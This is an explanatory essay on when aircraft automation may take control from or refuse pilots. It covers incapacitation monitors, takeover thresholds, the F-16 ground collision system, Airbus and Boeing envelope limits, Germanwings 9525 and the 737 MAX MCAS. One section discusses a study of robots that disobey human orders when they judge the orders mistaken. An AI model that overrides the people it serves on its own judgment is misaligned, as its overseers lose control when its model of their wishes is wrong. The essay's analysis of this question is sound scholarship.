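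Cabin crew could deliver the prompt in person, for example by visiting the cockpit every 15 minutes. If a pilot were equally likely to collapse at any moment, they would discover the collapse seven and a half minutes later on average. Zon and Roelen doubt that these visits would reliably reveal subtle incapacitation, and standard questions might lose their value once the answers became routine. Cargo flights may also have no cabin crew.

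### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that pilots suddenly become incapacitated once per million flight hours, which is close to the upper estimate for ages 55 to 64. The remaining figures in this example are invented. The monitor detects 99% of incapacitations and gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Over a million hours, it produces:

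- real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000

Only about 0.1% of alarms are real (0.99 ÷ 1,000.99). If the machine took control at every alarm, it would almost always take control from a healthy pilot.

Now suppose that each alarm triggers a series of prompts. An incapacitated pilot answers none of them, while a healthy pilot fails to answer only one time in 10,000. On average, 0.1 of the 1,000 false alarms would go unanswered, so about 91% of unanswered alarms (0.99 ÷ 1.09) would be real.

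This improvement depends on the two errors being independent, so that a healthy pilot who has set off a false alarm is no more likely to miss the prompts than any other healthy pilot. In a real cockpit, one cause could produce both errors. A pilot who leans down to pick something up may leave the camera's view and be unable to reach the button, and an electrical fault could disable both the camera and the button.

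| Healthy pilots who miss the prompts after a false alarm | Unanswered false alarms per million hours | Unanswered alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 9% |

The example also assumes that an incapacitated pilot cannot answer. A pilot with a subtle incapacitation can often answer, so prompts that filter out false alarms will also filter out some real ones. Prompts work better against sleep, because a loud one may wake the pilot.

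Prompts also take time. Three prompts of 30 seconds each would add 90 seconds to the monitor's response, about as long as a human colleague takes to notice a subtle incapacitation. Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) simulated such incapacitation in airline pilots and found that detection took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of 90 seconds. The EASA researchers adopted this average as the standard for a machine, although it comes from a single experiment more than fifty years old.

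### The case for flying the cruise alone

Zon and Roelen report that manufacturers argue cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long periods of cruise. New aircraft systems, procedures and training would make up for the absence of the second pilot. The longest flights now carry three or four pilots, who take turns to rest. Under the proposal, two pilots could fly some of these routes, and each would have more time to sleep. But Zon and Roelen expect no economic benefit unless regulators also extend the hours that pilots may work, and they found no sign of such a change.

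The cruise is a reasonable choice. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) identifies the phases near the ground as those where a slow transfer of control from an incapacitated pilot to the automation is most likely to cause an accident. At cruising altitude, an aircraft with a working autopilot can usually fly on for several minutes without anyone's help.

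Pilots also nap in their seats already, a practice called controlled rest. Hilditch (2020) studied 44 pilots at a long-haul airline and found that they took controlled rest on 46% of 239 flights. But EASA's guidance limits each rest to 45 minutes, while the proposed periods with only one pilot on the flight deck would last two to two and a half hours. A pilot napping in the next seat is also easier to wake than one asleep in a separate rest area.

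The second pilot has a good record as a safeguard. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989, in which the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely after all 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot, because charter aircraft are generally smaller and less automated, and accident records may omit incapacitations that ended harmlessly.

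A colleague can combine many kinds of evidence and ask what is wrong. In the survey, 3,369 pilots had noticed a colleague's closed eyes, 1,943 had noticed inappropriate actions or reactions, and 543 had seen a colleague turn pale. Monitoring by a colleague fails when one cause disables both pilots, as on Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005, or when one pilot deliberately crashes the aircraft, as on Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015.

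### The simulator experiments

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested what happens when a sleeping pilot has to help in an emergency. *Sleep inertia* is the grogginess and impaired thinking that can follow waking. Five crews arrived at an A320 simulator at three in the morning. In each crew, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit, wearing a small pad of electrodes that recorded his sleep.

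For three crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes into the rest period, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned two and a half hours of rest and faced the same fire 40 minutes later, when any sleep inertia should have passed.

The two groups did not differ in how long they took to complete the emergency actions. However, one of the three first officers who had just woken judged himself unfit to act, and his captain completed the actions alone, which the captain said took more effort. The researchers had planned for ten crews, each flying under both conditions, but could not recruit enough pilots. Comparing three crews with two could easily miss a substantial effect of sleep inertia.

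Pilots in the experiment were also more fatigued and bored while flying alone than before or after, and Zon and Roelen report that several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Flying alone may therefore increase the risk of the incapacitation that the monitor has to detect.

In September 2024, nine more crews flew an A350 simulator in Munich. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, had each crew handle a passenger whose illness worsened and the failure of two hydraulic systems. The resting pilots stayed awake in a briefing room or at a coffee bar, and returned about two minutes after the other pilot called them. To allow for sleep inertia, the procedure barred them from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes after the call.

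Five of the nine broke the rule during the medical emergency and six during the hydraulic failure, often by starting calculations to help the pilot who was flying. They were wide awake, which may have made the rule seem pointless, but several said that a fixed waiting time would not work in real operations either. Some suggested that returning pilots should judge their own recovery, but Zon and Roelen warn that people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia and may overestimate their ability.

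Two pilots made mistakes that a colleague checking each action might have caught. One accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off another warning. The other chose to divert to a closed airport, and discovered the error while explaining the decision to the returning captain. All nine crews used the single-pilot procedure, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary crews would make similar mistakes.

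Pilots also said they might hesitate to wake a colleague without a good reason, especially the captain. A pilot who felt slightly unwell might therefore wait too long to ask for help. Neither experiment simulated an incapacitated pilot or tested a monitor, so their results show how well crews coped with other emergencies, not whether incapacitation would be detected.

### The verdict and the objections

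Even a prompt and accurate alarm would not immediately put a fit pilot at the controls. The resting pilot may need several minutes to reach the cockpit, and research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. In the survey, 4,794 pilots reported experiencing it in flight, for an average of 17 minutes. During this time the aircraft may have to fly itself. If the cabin also lost pressure rapidly at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would have only about 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand the alarm and put on an oxygen mask.

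In June 2025, Zon and Roelen concluded that researchers could not currently show that eMCO would be as safe as flying with two pilots in the cockpit. Their main concerns were incapacitation detection, cross-checking and sleep inertia. They judged existing monitors insufficient, especially for partial or subtle incapacitation, and thought the monitors would usually detect a problem later than a second pilot would. The manufacturers had said their aircraft would carry pilot monitors, but gave the researchers no details of how these worked or what they could detect. The conclusion leaves open whether a better system could meet the standard.

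The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union, argues that any reduction in proven safety standards would endanger people in the aircraft and on the ground. In October 2025 it reprinted a medical critique by Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*. Simons had worked on the EASA study's incapacitation report, so the article does not independently confirm that report's findings.

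One of the doctors' objections concerns the "1% rule" in the medical standards for airline pilots. Examiners can accept a risk of incapacitation of up to 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour, because they assume that a second pilot reduces the danger by a factor of 1,000. With only one pilot in the cockpit, the monitor, the automation and the sleeping colleague would together have to provide that reduction. The doctors also argue that a sudden loss of consciousness might be a catastrophic failure if nobody woke the other pilot in time. Certification rules require catastrophic failures to be far less likely than the "major" ones the EASA researchers had in mind.

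Their other objections are more practical. Data from current long-haul flights, which always have at least two pilots in the cockpit, cannot predict how alert one pilot would stay alone between two and six in the morning. A pilot with diarrhoea might have to declare an incapacitation to use the toilet, which would end the other pilot's rest.

Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA wants further research and new technology before it recommends any reduction in crew. In the longer term, the agency foresees a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, performance and incapacitation. Manufacturers would first have to show that this technology improves safety on normal two-pilot flights. Engineers could use those flights to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, while a second pilot would still be there to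 notice the cases it misses.

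## When the machine may take control or refuse a command

A monitor that indicates the pilot is unconscious may be wrong, so the machine has to act on a probability. It may take control from a healthy pilot, or wait while nobody is flying. How high the probability must be before the machine takes over depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### The takeover threshold

Let p be the probability that the person cannot avert the harm. In that case, a takeover removes a risk b. If the person could have coped, the takeover is needless and adds a risk f, because a sudden manoeuvre can injure people or go wrong. The reasoning is then the same as for acting on an uncertain fault, except that the uncertainty is about the person. The machine should take over when:

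p > f ÷ (f + b)

As an example with invented values, suppose an aircraft is heading for a mountain. If the pilot cannot act, an automatic pull-up cuts the chance of death by 90 percentage points (b = 0.9). A needless pull-up causes a fatal accident one time in 1,000 (f = 0.001). The machine should take over if the chance that the pilot cannot act is above f ÷ (b + f) = 0.001 ÷ 0.901, or about 0.11%. It should therefore take over even if there is a 99.8% chance that the pilot would have coped.

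| Takeover | f | b | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very safe manoeuvre | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.011% |
| The example above | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.11% |
| Violent manoeuvre | 0.05 | 0.9 | 5.3% |
| The example above, started too late to work well | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0% |

Making the manoeuvre ten times safer reduces the certainty required for a takeover to about a tenth of what it was. Engineers who cannot make a pilot monitor reliable can therefore compensate for some of its errors by making the aircraft's actions after a takeover safer.

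With a threshold as low as 0.11%, a machine that acted whenever p was just above it would make about 900 needless takeovers for each useful one, and pilots would soon switch it off. Needless takeovers would therefore also lead to a loss of protection, which f should include. If this loss adds 0.01 to f in the example, the threshold rises to 1.2%.

Waiting also provides evidence about whether the pilot can act. A pilot who sees the mountain will normally turn away, so each second without a response makes it more likely that the pilot can't act. But b falls sharply once the aircraft is too close for the manoeuvre to clear the ground, so the best time to take over is usually just before that point.

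### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) works on this principle. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation, distraction or unconsciousness.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide by developers of open-source versions of the system, describes its two main parts, a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If the monitor finds that a collision is highly likely, the controller rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft away from the ground. The system does not need to determine why the pilot has failed to act, so it avoids the difficulty of diagnosing incapacitation from a pulse or closed eyes.

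On 5 May 2016, the system rescued a student pilot from an allied country who had lost consciousness over Arizona. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports that he had been pulling up to 8.4 times the normal force of gravity, which can drain blood from the brain. His aircraft dived from 17,000 feet at full power. It was pointing 55 degrees below the horizon and flying at more than 600 knots when his instructor radioed him three times to recover. The system took over at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes his meeting that August with the engineers and test pilots who had tested the system.

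How long such a system can wait depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. At a constant speed V, an aircraft diving at an angle γ loses this much height before it levels off:

height lost = (V² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the strength of the pull, measured in g. At the speed and angle reported for the Arizona dive, a 5 g pull, typical for the F-16's system, takes about 3,800 feet of altitude, plus whatever the aircraft loses while rolling upright. A 2 g pull would take about 13,000 feet, more than the aircraft had left.

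Civilian autopilots generally stay below 2 g, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a roadmap that contractors wrote for the FAA. A gentler pull has to begin earlier, when the pilot may still be planning to turn away, so it will more often be unnecessary. But light aircraft fly more slowly and can turn tightly. Their version of the system considers at least three escapes (climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right) and can wait as long as one remains open. LeClair and colleagues report that in early flight tests with several escape paths, the maneuvers needed much less force than engineers had expected.

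### Three requirements in order of priority

The designers of the F-16's system ranked its requirements:

1. do no harm;
2. do not impede the pilot;
3. avoid collisions with the ground.

The safety system's purpose comes last in its order of priorities, and that order determines what the system does under uncertainty. For example, if it cannot verify the reading of the aircraft's attitude, it switches itself off, because a pull-up based on a false reading could fly a healthy pilot into the ground. The pilot then loses protection just when the instruments may be wrong.

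The second requirement exists because pilots disable systems that keep interrupting them. A needless pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot, which could cause the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent.

The designers changed their minds about the pilot's override during testing, according to a summary by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre. Pilots insisted on final authority, so the original version always let them override the automatic recovery with the stick. But pushing the stick the wrong way for only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. A disoriented pilot is likely to push the wrong way, and even a healthy one may move the stick in surprise.

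The engineers responded by locking the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot can still pull the nose up harder, within the limit on the angle of attack, and can cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing with 19 pounds of force. The pilot can therefore still stop the recovery deliberately, but an accidental command usually won't stop it. By this report's definitions, the system has full control if the pilot is unconscious, but not if the pilot is conscious and knows about the switch.

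### What the rescues show

Flight tests of the present system began in 2009, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of tests covered 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, and ended over Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014.

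In the most recent count, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). An older count, in the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also says that controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. According to the FAA VAIL Project, F-16s had no such accident in the first eight years after the system was installed.

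These figures come from organisations that build, buy or promote the technology, and each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept for the unconscious student in Arizona but less certain for a pilot who was awake and might have pulled up a second later. Even so, a dozen rescues and years without an accident of this type are strong evidence for letting a machine take control in a narrowly defined emergency.

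A count of saves does not include needless activations. LeClair and colleagues, whose project team included test pilots and engineers from the F-16 and F-35 programmes, write that military users expect some of these because of technological limits and the demands of combat flying. They do not give a rate for the F-16, so the record shows the benefits of takeovers much better than their drawbacks.

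The system also cannot move the throttle, The Aviationist notes, so it may be unable to recover an aircraft that needs less power. Taiwanese lawmakers pressed for faster installation after an F-16V disappeared during a training flight in January 2026, but the system might not have prevented the loss. It relies on the aircraft's computers, and Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force thinks a computer failure may have caused the loss.

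Other forces are adopting the technology anyway. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two types of jet. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's combat fleet, describes a plan to combine it with a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft.

### The risk ratio for light aircraft

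A civilian regulator has to consider the crashes that a safety system might cause. LeClair and colleagues propose measuring the net effect with a *risk ratio*, borrowed from the systems that keep airliners from colliding with each other:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it

A ratio of 1 means that the system leaves the number of collisions unchanged, and a ratio above 1 means that it causes more collisions than it prevents. The numerator counts collisions that the system was never designed to prevent, collisions that it tries and fails to prevent, and collisions that it causes. Suppose a group of aircraft would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, they have 10 of the first kind, 4 of the second and 1 of the third, so the ratio is 15 ÷ 100, or 0.15.

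The ratio counts all deaths equally, so a system could cause several crashes and still score well if it prevented many more. LeClair and colleagues are less willing to accept this exchange. They argue that failing to rescue someone already in danger is more tolerable than endangering someone who was safe, so their proposed limits require the second to be much rarer.

| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
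| Needless activation in the cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| Needless activation while flying continuously at the minimum clearance above mountains | 1 per 10 hours |
| Failed attempt to avoid the ground | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| False activation that creates a risk of collision, in the cruise | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| False activation that creates a risk of collision, near an airport | 1 per 10,000 hours |

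The limits on dangerous false activations are stricter than the others, but not especially strict. American general aviation, which includes most private flying, had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in the 2019 fiscal year. If these false activations happened as often as the cruise limit allows and every one ended in a fatal crash, that rate would roughly double. The limits are acceptable only if pilots can stop nearly all of these activations from becoming crashes.

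For this reason, the roadmap requires a way for the pilot to disconnect the system immediately. It also proposes that the warning stay on after a disconnection as long as the ground remains a threat, in case the pilot was wrong. On a clear day, a pilot can look out and see that a pull-up is unnecessary. In cloud, the pilot has to check other instruments first, and LeClair and colleagues class a false activation there as more severe. Near airports, where the proposed limit is loosest and there is least height to spare, they suggest the system strongly suppress its own activations.

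According to the roadmap, the rescue manoeuvre should do better than an average pilot would at the same moment. Its written requirement compares the system's chance of success with the pilot's chance of catastrophe, a test that almost any system would pass. The worked example makes the intended comparison clearer. If one flight in 1,000 would hit the ground from the point at which the system takes over, the system must fail less than once in 1,000 times.

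The takeover rule gives nearly the same answer. With p = 0.001 and b = 0.9, the takeover is worthwhile only if f is below about 0.0009. The rule makes it clearer which failures matter most, because f applies to the 999 pilots in 1,000 who would have been fine. A system that harms those pilots adds to the risk, whereas one that only fails to help the thousandth leaves it unchanged.

The time a pilot has left to react is a practical basis for choosing when the machine should take over. Air Force test crews treat more than 8 seconds as routine and less than 2.5 seconds as high risk, and they require a trusted automatic recovery system below 1.5 seconds. For an unaware or disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues suggest that the machine take over with 4 to 10 seconds left. They base this on 53 flights of an experimental system, which produced few needless activations but had critical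 software deficiencies. The flights totalled 61.3 hours, which is far too short a time to confirm a rate of one per 1,000.

### Hard limits and soft limits

A machine can also refuse part of a command without taking over. It enforces a *hard limit* whatever the person commands, but lets the person override a *soft limit*. Of the two largest airliner makers, one chose hard limits and the other chose soft limits.

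In its normal mode, the Airbus A320 will not bank more than 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g or exceed a maximum angle of attack, however far the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777 only resists such manoeuvres. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, its control wheel pushes back towards a shallower angle, but a pilot who uses enough force can bank further.

Airbus's reason for hard limits is that they let a pilot use all of the aircraft's safe performance. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will make the aircraft climb as steeply as it can without stalling or overloading the wings. Without the limits, the pilot has a few frightening seconds to judge how hard to pull, and may pull too little or too much.

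Boeing reasons that the pilot is responsible for the flight and that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot may have good reason to risk bending the aircraft to avoid hitting the ground. Supporters of this view often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, which permanently bent the wings and tore pieces from the tail, and then landed. Supporters of hard limits reply that such limits would probably have kept the aircraft from banking and diving so steeply.

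Both sides can also find support in the ditching of US Airways flight 1549, an A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled its engines. Everyone survived. American accident investigators found that the hard limits let the captain pull the stick fully back at low speed without risk of a stall, but that a feature of the same software, meant to damp oscillations, had weakened his final commands to raise the nose.

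A hard limit depends on accurate measurements. On the Lufthansa flight with two frozen sensors, the protection pushed the nose down while the co-pilot pulled back. The co-pilot could have overcome a soft limit more easily, but so could a panicking pilot who was causing a real stall. Hard limits are therefore the better choice when the sensors are very reliable and commands beyond the limit are almost always mistakes. Comparing the two makers' accident rates would not show which kind of limit is safer, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes, pilot training and other factors.

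### Vostok 1 and Germanwings 9525

Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, orbited the Earth in Vostok 1 on 12 April 1961. The spacecraft flew automatically, and its manual controls were locked because Soviet doctors did not know whether weightlessness would impair his mind. He could unlock the controls by entering a three-digit code, which he carried in a sealed envelope. The designers reasoned that if he could open the envelope and enter the code, he was sane enough to fly.

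Most takeover systems treat the person as fit until there is evidence otherwise, but Vostok 1 treated the pilot as unfit until he showed otherwise. This made some sense because nobody had any experience of a human mind in orbit, so the probability that the pilot would be unfit was very uncertain, and the automatic system had already brought dogs back alive. But several of Gagarin's colleagues told him the code for manual control before launch, though he never needed it. They presumably worried more about the automatic system failing while the pilot fumbled for the envelope containing the code than about a deranged pilot.

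The code could test only whether a pilot was able to think, not what he intended to do. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door and changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The A320 descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately.

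An incapacitation monitor would not have detected a problem, because the pilot was awake and using the controls. The A320's hard limits did not stop him because they restrict how the aircraft flies, not where it goes, and the autopilot's smooth descent stayed well within them. He ignored a warning to pull up shortly before the impact.

The F-16's system would not have been enough in this case, since a pilot who wanted to crash could override it with the paddle switch. To make an aircraft that always refuses to fly into the ground, designers would have to remove the override, but then a pilot could not correct the system when its map or position was wrong. The computer cannot distinguish a good pilot cancelling a false pull-up from a murderous one cancelling a necessary pull-up.

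Deliberate crashes are also very rare. Suppose a pilot deliberately causes one in every 100 million airline flights, and a system that pilots could not override would prevent all of them. If the system caused more than one comparable crash in 100 million flights, it would kill more people than it saved. That standard is hard to meet for software that must be able to block any command from the crew.

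Refusing one command would not be enough, either. The co-pilot could have turned off the autopilot and dived by hand, or shut off the fuel to the engines. An airliner has no safe state in the air, so a machine designed to keep control from a malicious pilot would need to block all of these actions and take full control of the aircraft for the rest of the flight, including finding an airport and landing.

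A narrower refusal is easier to defend. An autopilot could reject a target altitude below the surrounding mountains and alert the airline, but still let the pilot fly by hand. This would not have stopped a determined pilot, but it might have gained time, and it would also catch accidental entries. Regulators and investigators focused their remedies mainly on people. EASA quickly recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, and the BEA's recommendations focused on pilots' mental health and on when doctors should break confidentiality.

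### The dispute over final authority

Charles Billings, a NASA scientist who studied cockpit automation, argued that the human operator must stay in command. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of its design standards, adopts this as a rule and gives two reasons from his work: the user is ultimately responsible for the task, and automation can fail. Pilots' organisations have generally agreed, and American law makes the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of the aircraft.

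The argument from responsibility is weaker than the argument from failure. It would be unfair to blame pilots for something they could not control, but passengers mainly want to survive, and a rule that lets the responsible person kill them by mistake does not protect them. One could also hold someone else responsible, such as the manufacturer, for what happens after a takeover. The argument from failure applies to people as well as machines, so it supports human authority only where people are more likely than the machine to be right.

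Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, concluded that authority should depend on the situation. One of his examples is an engine failure during take-off. Below a speed called V1, the pilot can still stop on the runway, and above it the aircraft has to fly. If the engine fails well below V1, the pilot has time to consider whether the warning is genuine, but if it fails an instant before, the aircraft will pass V1 before the pilot can decide. Inagaki's mathematical analysis favoured giving the decision to the machine in that short interval and to the pilot when there is more time.

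He and his colleagues also suggested a step between levels 6 and 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in which the machine announces what it is about to do and then immediately does it. The announcement leaves no time for a veto, but it makes the action less of a surprise.

The FAA's chapter contains both views. Alongside the rule from Billings, it cites Inagaki for a recommendation that automation should not be able to veto users' actions without giving them a means of override, unless they have too little time to decide. In *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, Atkins (2009) tries to define the exception more exactly. The human keeps final authority until the risk becomes "grave". The machine then takes over at the last moment, after a warning if time permits, and does only what is needed to return the vehicle to a safe state.

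A rule that gives the machine authority only in emergencies depends on the machine's ability to recognise a grave risk. If a frozen sensor falsely indicates a stall, the rule will still give the machine authority. Billings would regard this as a reason to leave the pilot in charge. The F-16 tests are a reason to resist a general rule favouring either the pilot or the machine. The engineers began with an override that was always available, measured the altitude lost by using it, and restricted it for one manoeuvre lasting a few seconds. They also kept a switch that turns the whole system off.

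### When disobedience helps

Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the same question with a mathematical model. At each step, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of each action depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot estimates them from the orders it has received so far and chooses the action that looks best by that estimate.

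The outcome depends on how well a person's orders match their preferences. If the person never makes a mistake, the robot can do no better than obey. The model mostly assumes a person who makes mistakes but is more likely to order an action the more valuable it is. A robot that correctly models such a person does at least as well as one that always obeys, and it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

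A simplified example shows why. Suppose that there are two hatches, and the person wants to shut whichever one will stop a leak. From what it has learned so far, the machine puts the probability that this is hatch A at 90%. The person picks the right hatch 80% of the time and orders the machine to shut B. The probability that B is right is now:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

The order raises the probability of B from 10% to 31%, but A is still more likely to be right. Always obeying in such cases would be right 80% of the time, while always shutting A would be right 90% of the time.

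Now suppose the machine's estimate is wrong, and A is the right hatch only half the time. The obedient machine is still right 80% of the time, because its performance depends only on the person. The disobedient one is right only 50% of the time, and its confidence level is the same as before.

Milli and colleagues found a similar weakness in their simulations. If the robot's model left out something that the person cared about, the robot could keep misreading orders however many it received, and do worse than if it had obeyed blindly. A robot that considered too many possible preferences was less dangerous. It learned more slowly, but it tended to obey more at first because it could explain more orders as sensible. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience, and that a robot could begin by obeying while counting how often it would have acted differently.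 Frequent disagreement early on would be a sign that its model was missing something.

The model fits the honest mistakes of a tired or confused operator much better than it fits the Germanwings crash, which the co-pilot caused deliberately. Its robot is designed to serve the preferences of the person giving the orders, so if it had correctly inferred what the co-pilot wanted, it would have helped him crash the plane. A machine that protects passengers from their pilot needs a goal chosen by someone other than the pilot, such as staying above the ground.

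The suggested period of obedience would also be hard to apply to rare emergencies. A household robot might receive hundreds of orders in a week and compare each with what it would have chosen, but an aircraft may need to refuse a command only once in its lifetime. Its designers have to decide in advance which commands it will refuse, and test those refusals in simulators and in flight.

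## Whether people can override the machine in time

When a machine takes control wrongly or refuses a sound command, somebody has to override it. A person can do this in four ways:

- veto an action that the machine has announced, such as a hatch that will shut in thirty seconds;
- overpower the machine by working against it through the controls, as the Lufthansa co-pilot did when he pulled back on the stick;
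- disconnect the one function that has gone wrong;
- shut the whole system down.

The machine keeps acting while a person overpowers it, so the person has to keep up the effort until the fault ends. Disconnecting one function ends the problem, but the person has to know which function to disconnect. Shutting down the whole system takes less diagnosis, but the person then has to do everything else the system was doing.

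An override of any kind succeeds only if:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time available

The time available ends when the harm becomes unavoidable. It ends earlier if the control that the person needs stops having any physical effect.

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners ran out of time in different ways. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 before its pilots had worked out what was wrong. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, reached the right switches in about 40 seconds but could not move the control they needed next. The two accidents killed 346 people.

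### How MCAS moved the tail

Pilots *trim* an airliner by changing the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. On the 737 they can trim with electric switches on the control wheel, or by hand with a large wheel beside their knees. When the angle of attack was high, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

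The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, explains why Boeing added the automated control system MCAS to the 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Certification rules do not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

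The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor gave a false high reading, the following cycle began once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, by as much as 2.5 degrees at low speed.
2. A pilot could interrupt the movement with the electric trim switches.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again.

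A pilot who trimmed back only part of each movement therefore ended every cycle with the nose trimmed further down. KNKT lists three ways to escape. The crew could stop using the electric trim, which would keep MCAS from restarting. They could trim back the whole movement every time. Or they could cut the power to the trim motor with two cutout switches and turn the wheel by hand. Neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS, so a crew could not have known about the first option.

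### The three-second assumption

Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in the aircraft's flight within three seconds. MCAS would move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the full 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds. A pilot who trimmed after three seconds would stop the movement at 0.81 degrees, about a third of the way through.

The Lion Air captain reacted to the first MCAS activation in less than two seconds, but he did so by pulling on the column. MCAS ran for ten seconds before he used the trim switches. At the second activation, he took eight seconds to use them. KNKT considers this understandable because the pilots noticed a heavier column, and the natural response is to pull harder.

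Boeing's simulator tests did not expose the problem. They covered a movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, but not the 2.5 degrees possible at low speed or the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to trim back each time.

On this basis Boeing classed an unwanted activation as a "major" failure, the category below "hazardous". The rules required neither detailed failure analyses nor a second sensor for that category. KNKT argues that such analyses could have revealed the dependence on one sensor. Boeing's records also showed 25 activations of the stall warning during or soon after take-off in 17 years of 737 flights, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings. That rate, about one per 10 million flight hours, is close to the maximum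 the rules allow for a hazardous failure and far above the maximum for a catastrophic one.

### Lion Air flight 610

A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. Engineers in Denpasar had just replaced the left sensor, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The crew needed three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening, even though a third pilot sitting behind them warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain then cut the power with the cutout switches. He later restored it, felt the nose drop, and cut it again.

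The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain recorded three warnings in the aircraft's log, about airspeed, altitude and control feel, but left out the stall warning and the crew's use of the cutout switches. The engineers in Jakarta worked on the symptoms he had listed, and the next crew took off without knowing how he had solved the problem.

As the nose lifted the next morning, the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side and continued for most of the flight. The pilots received messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. An angle-of-attack disagreement message would have pointed more directly to the cause, but it never appeared. Boeing's description of the aircraft included this message, but a software error made it work only with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

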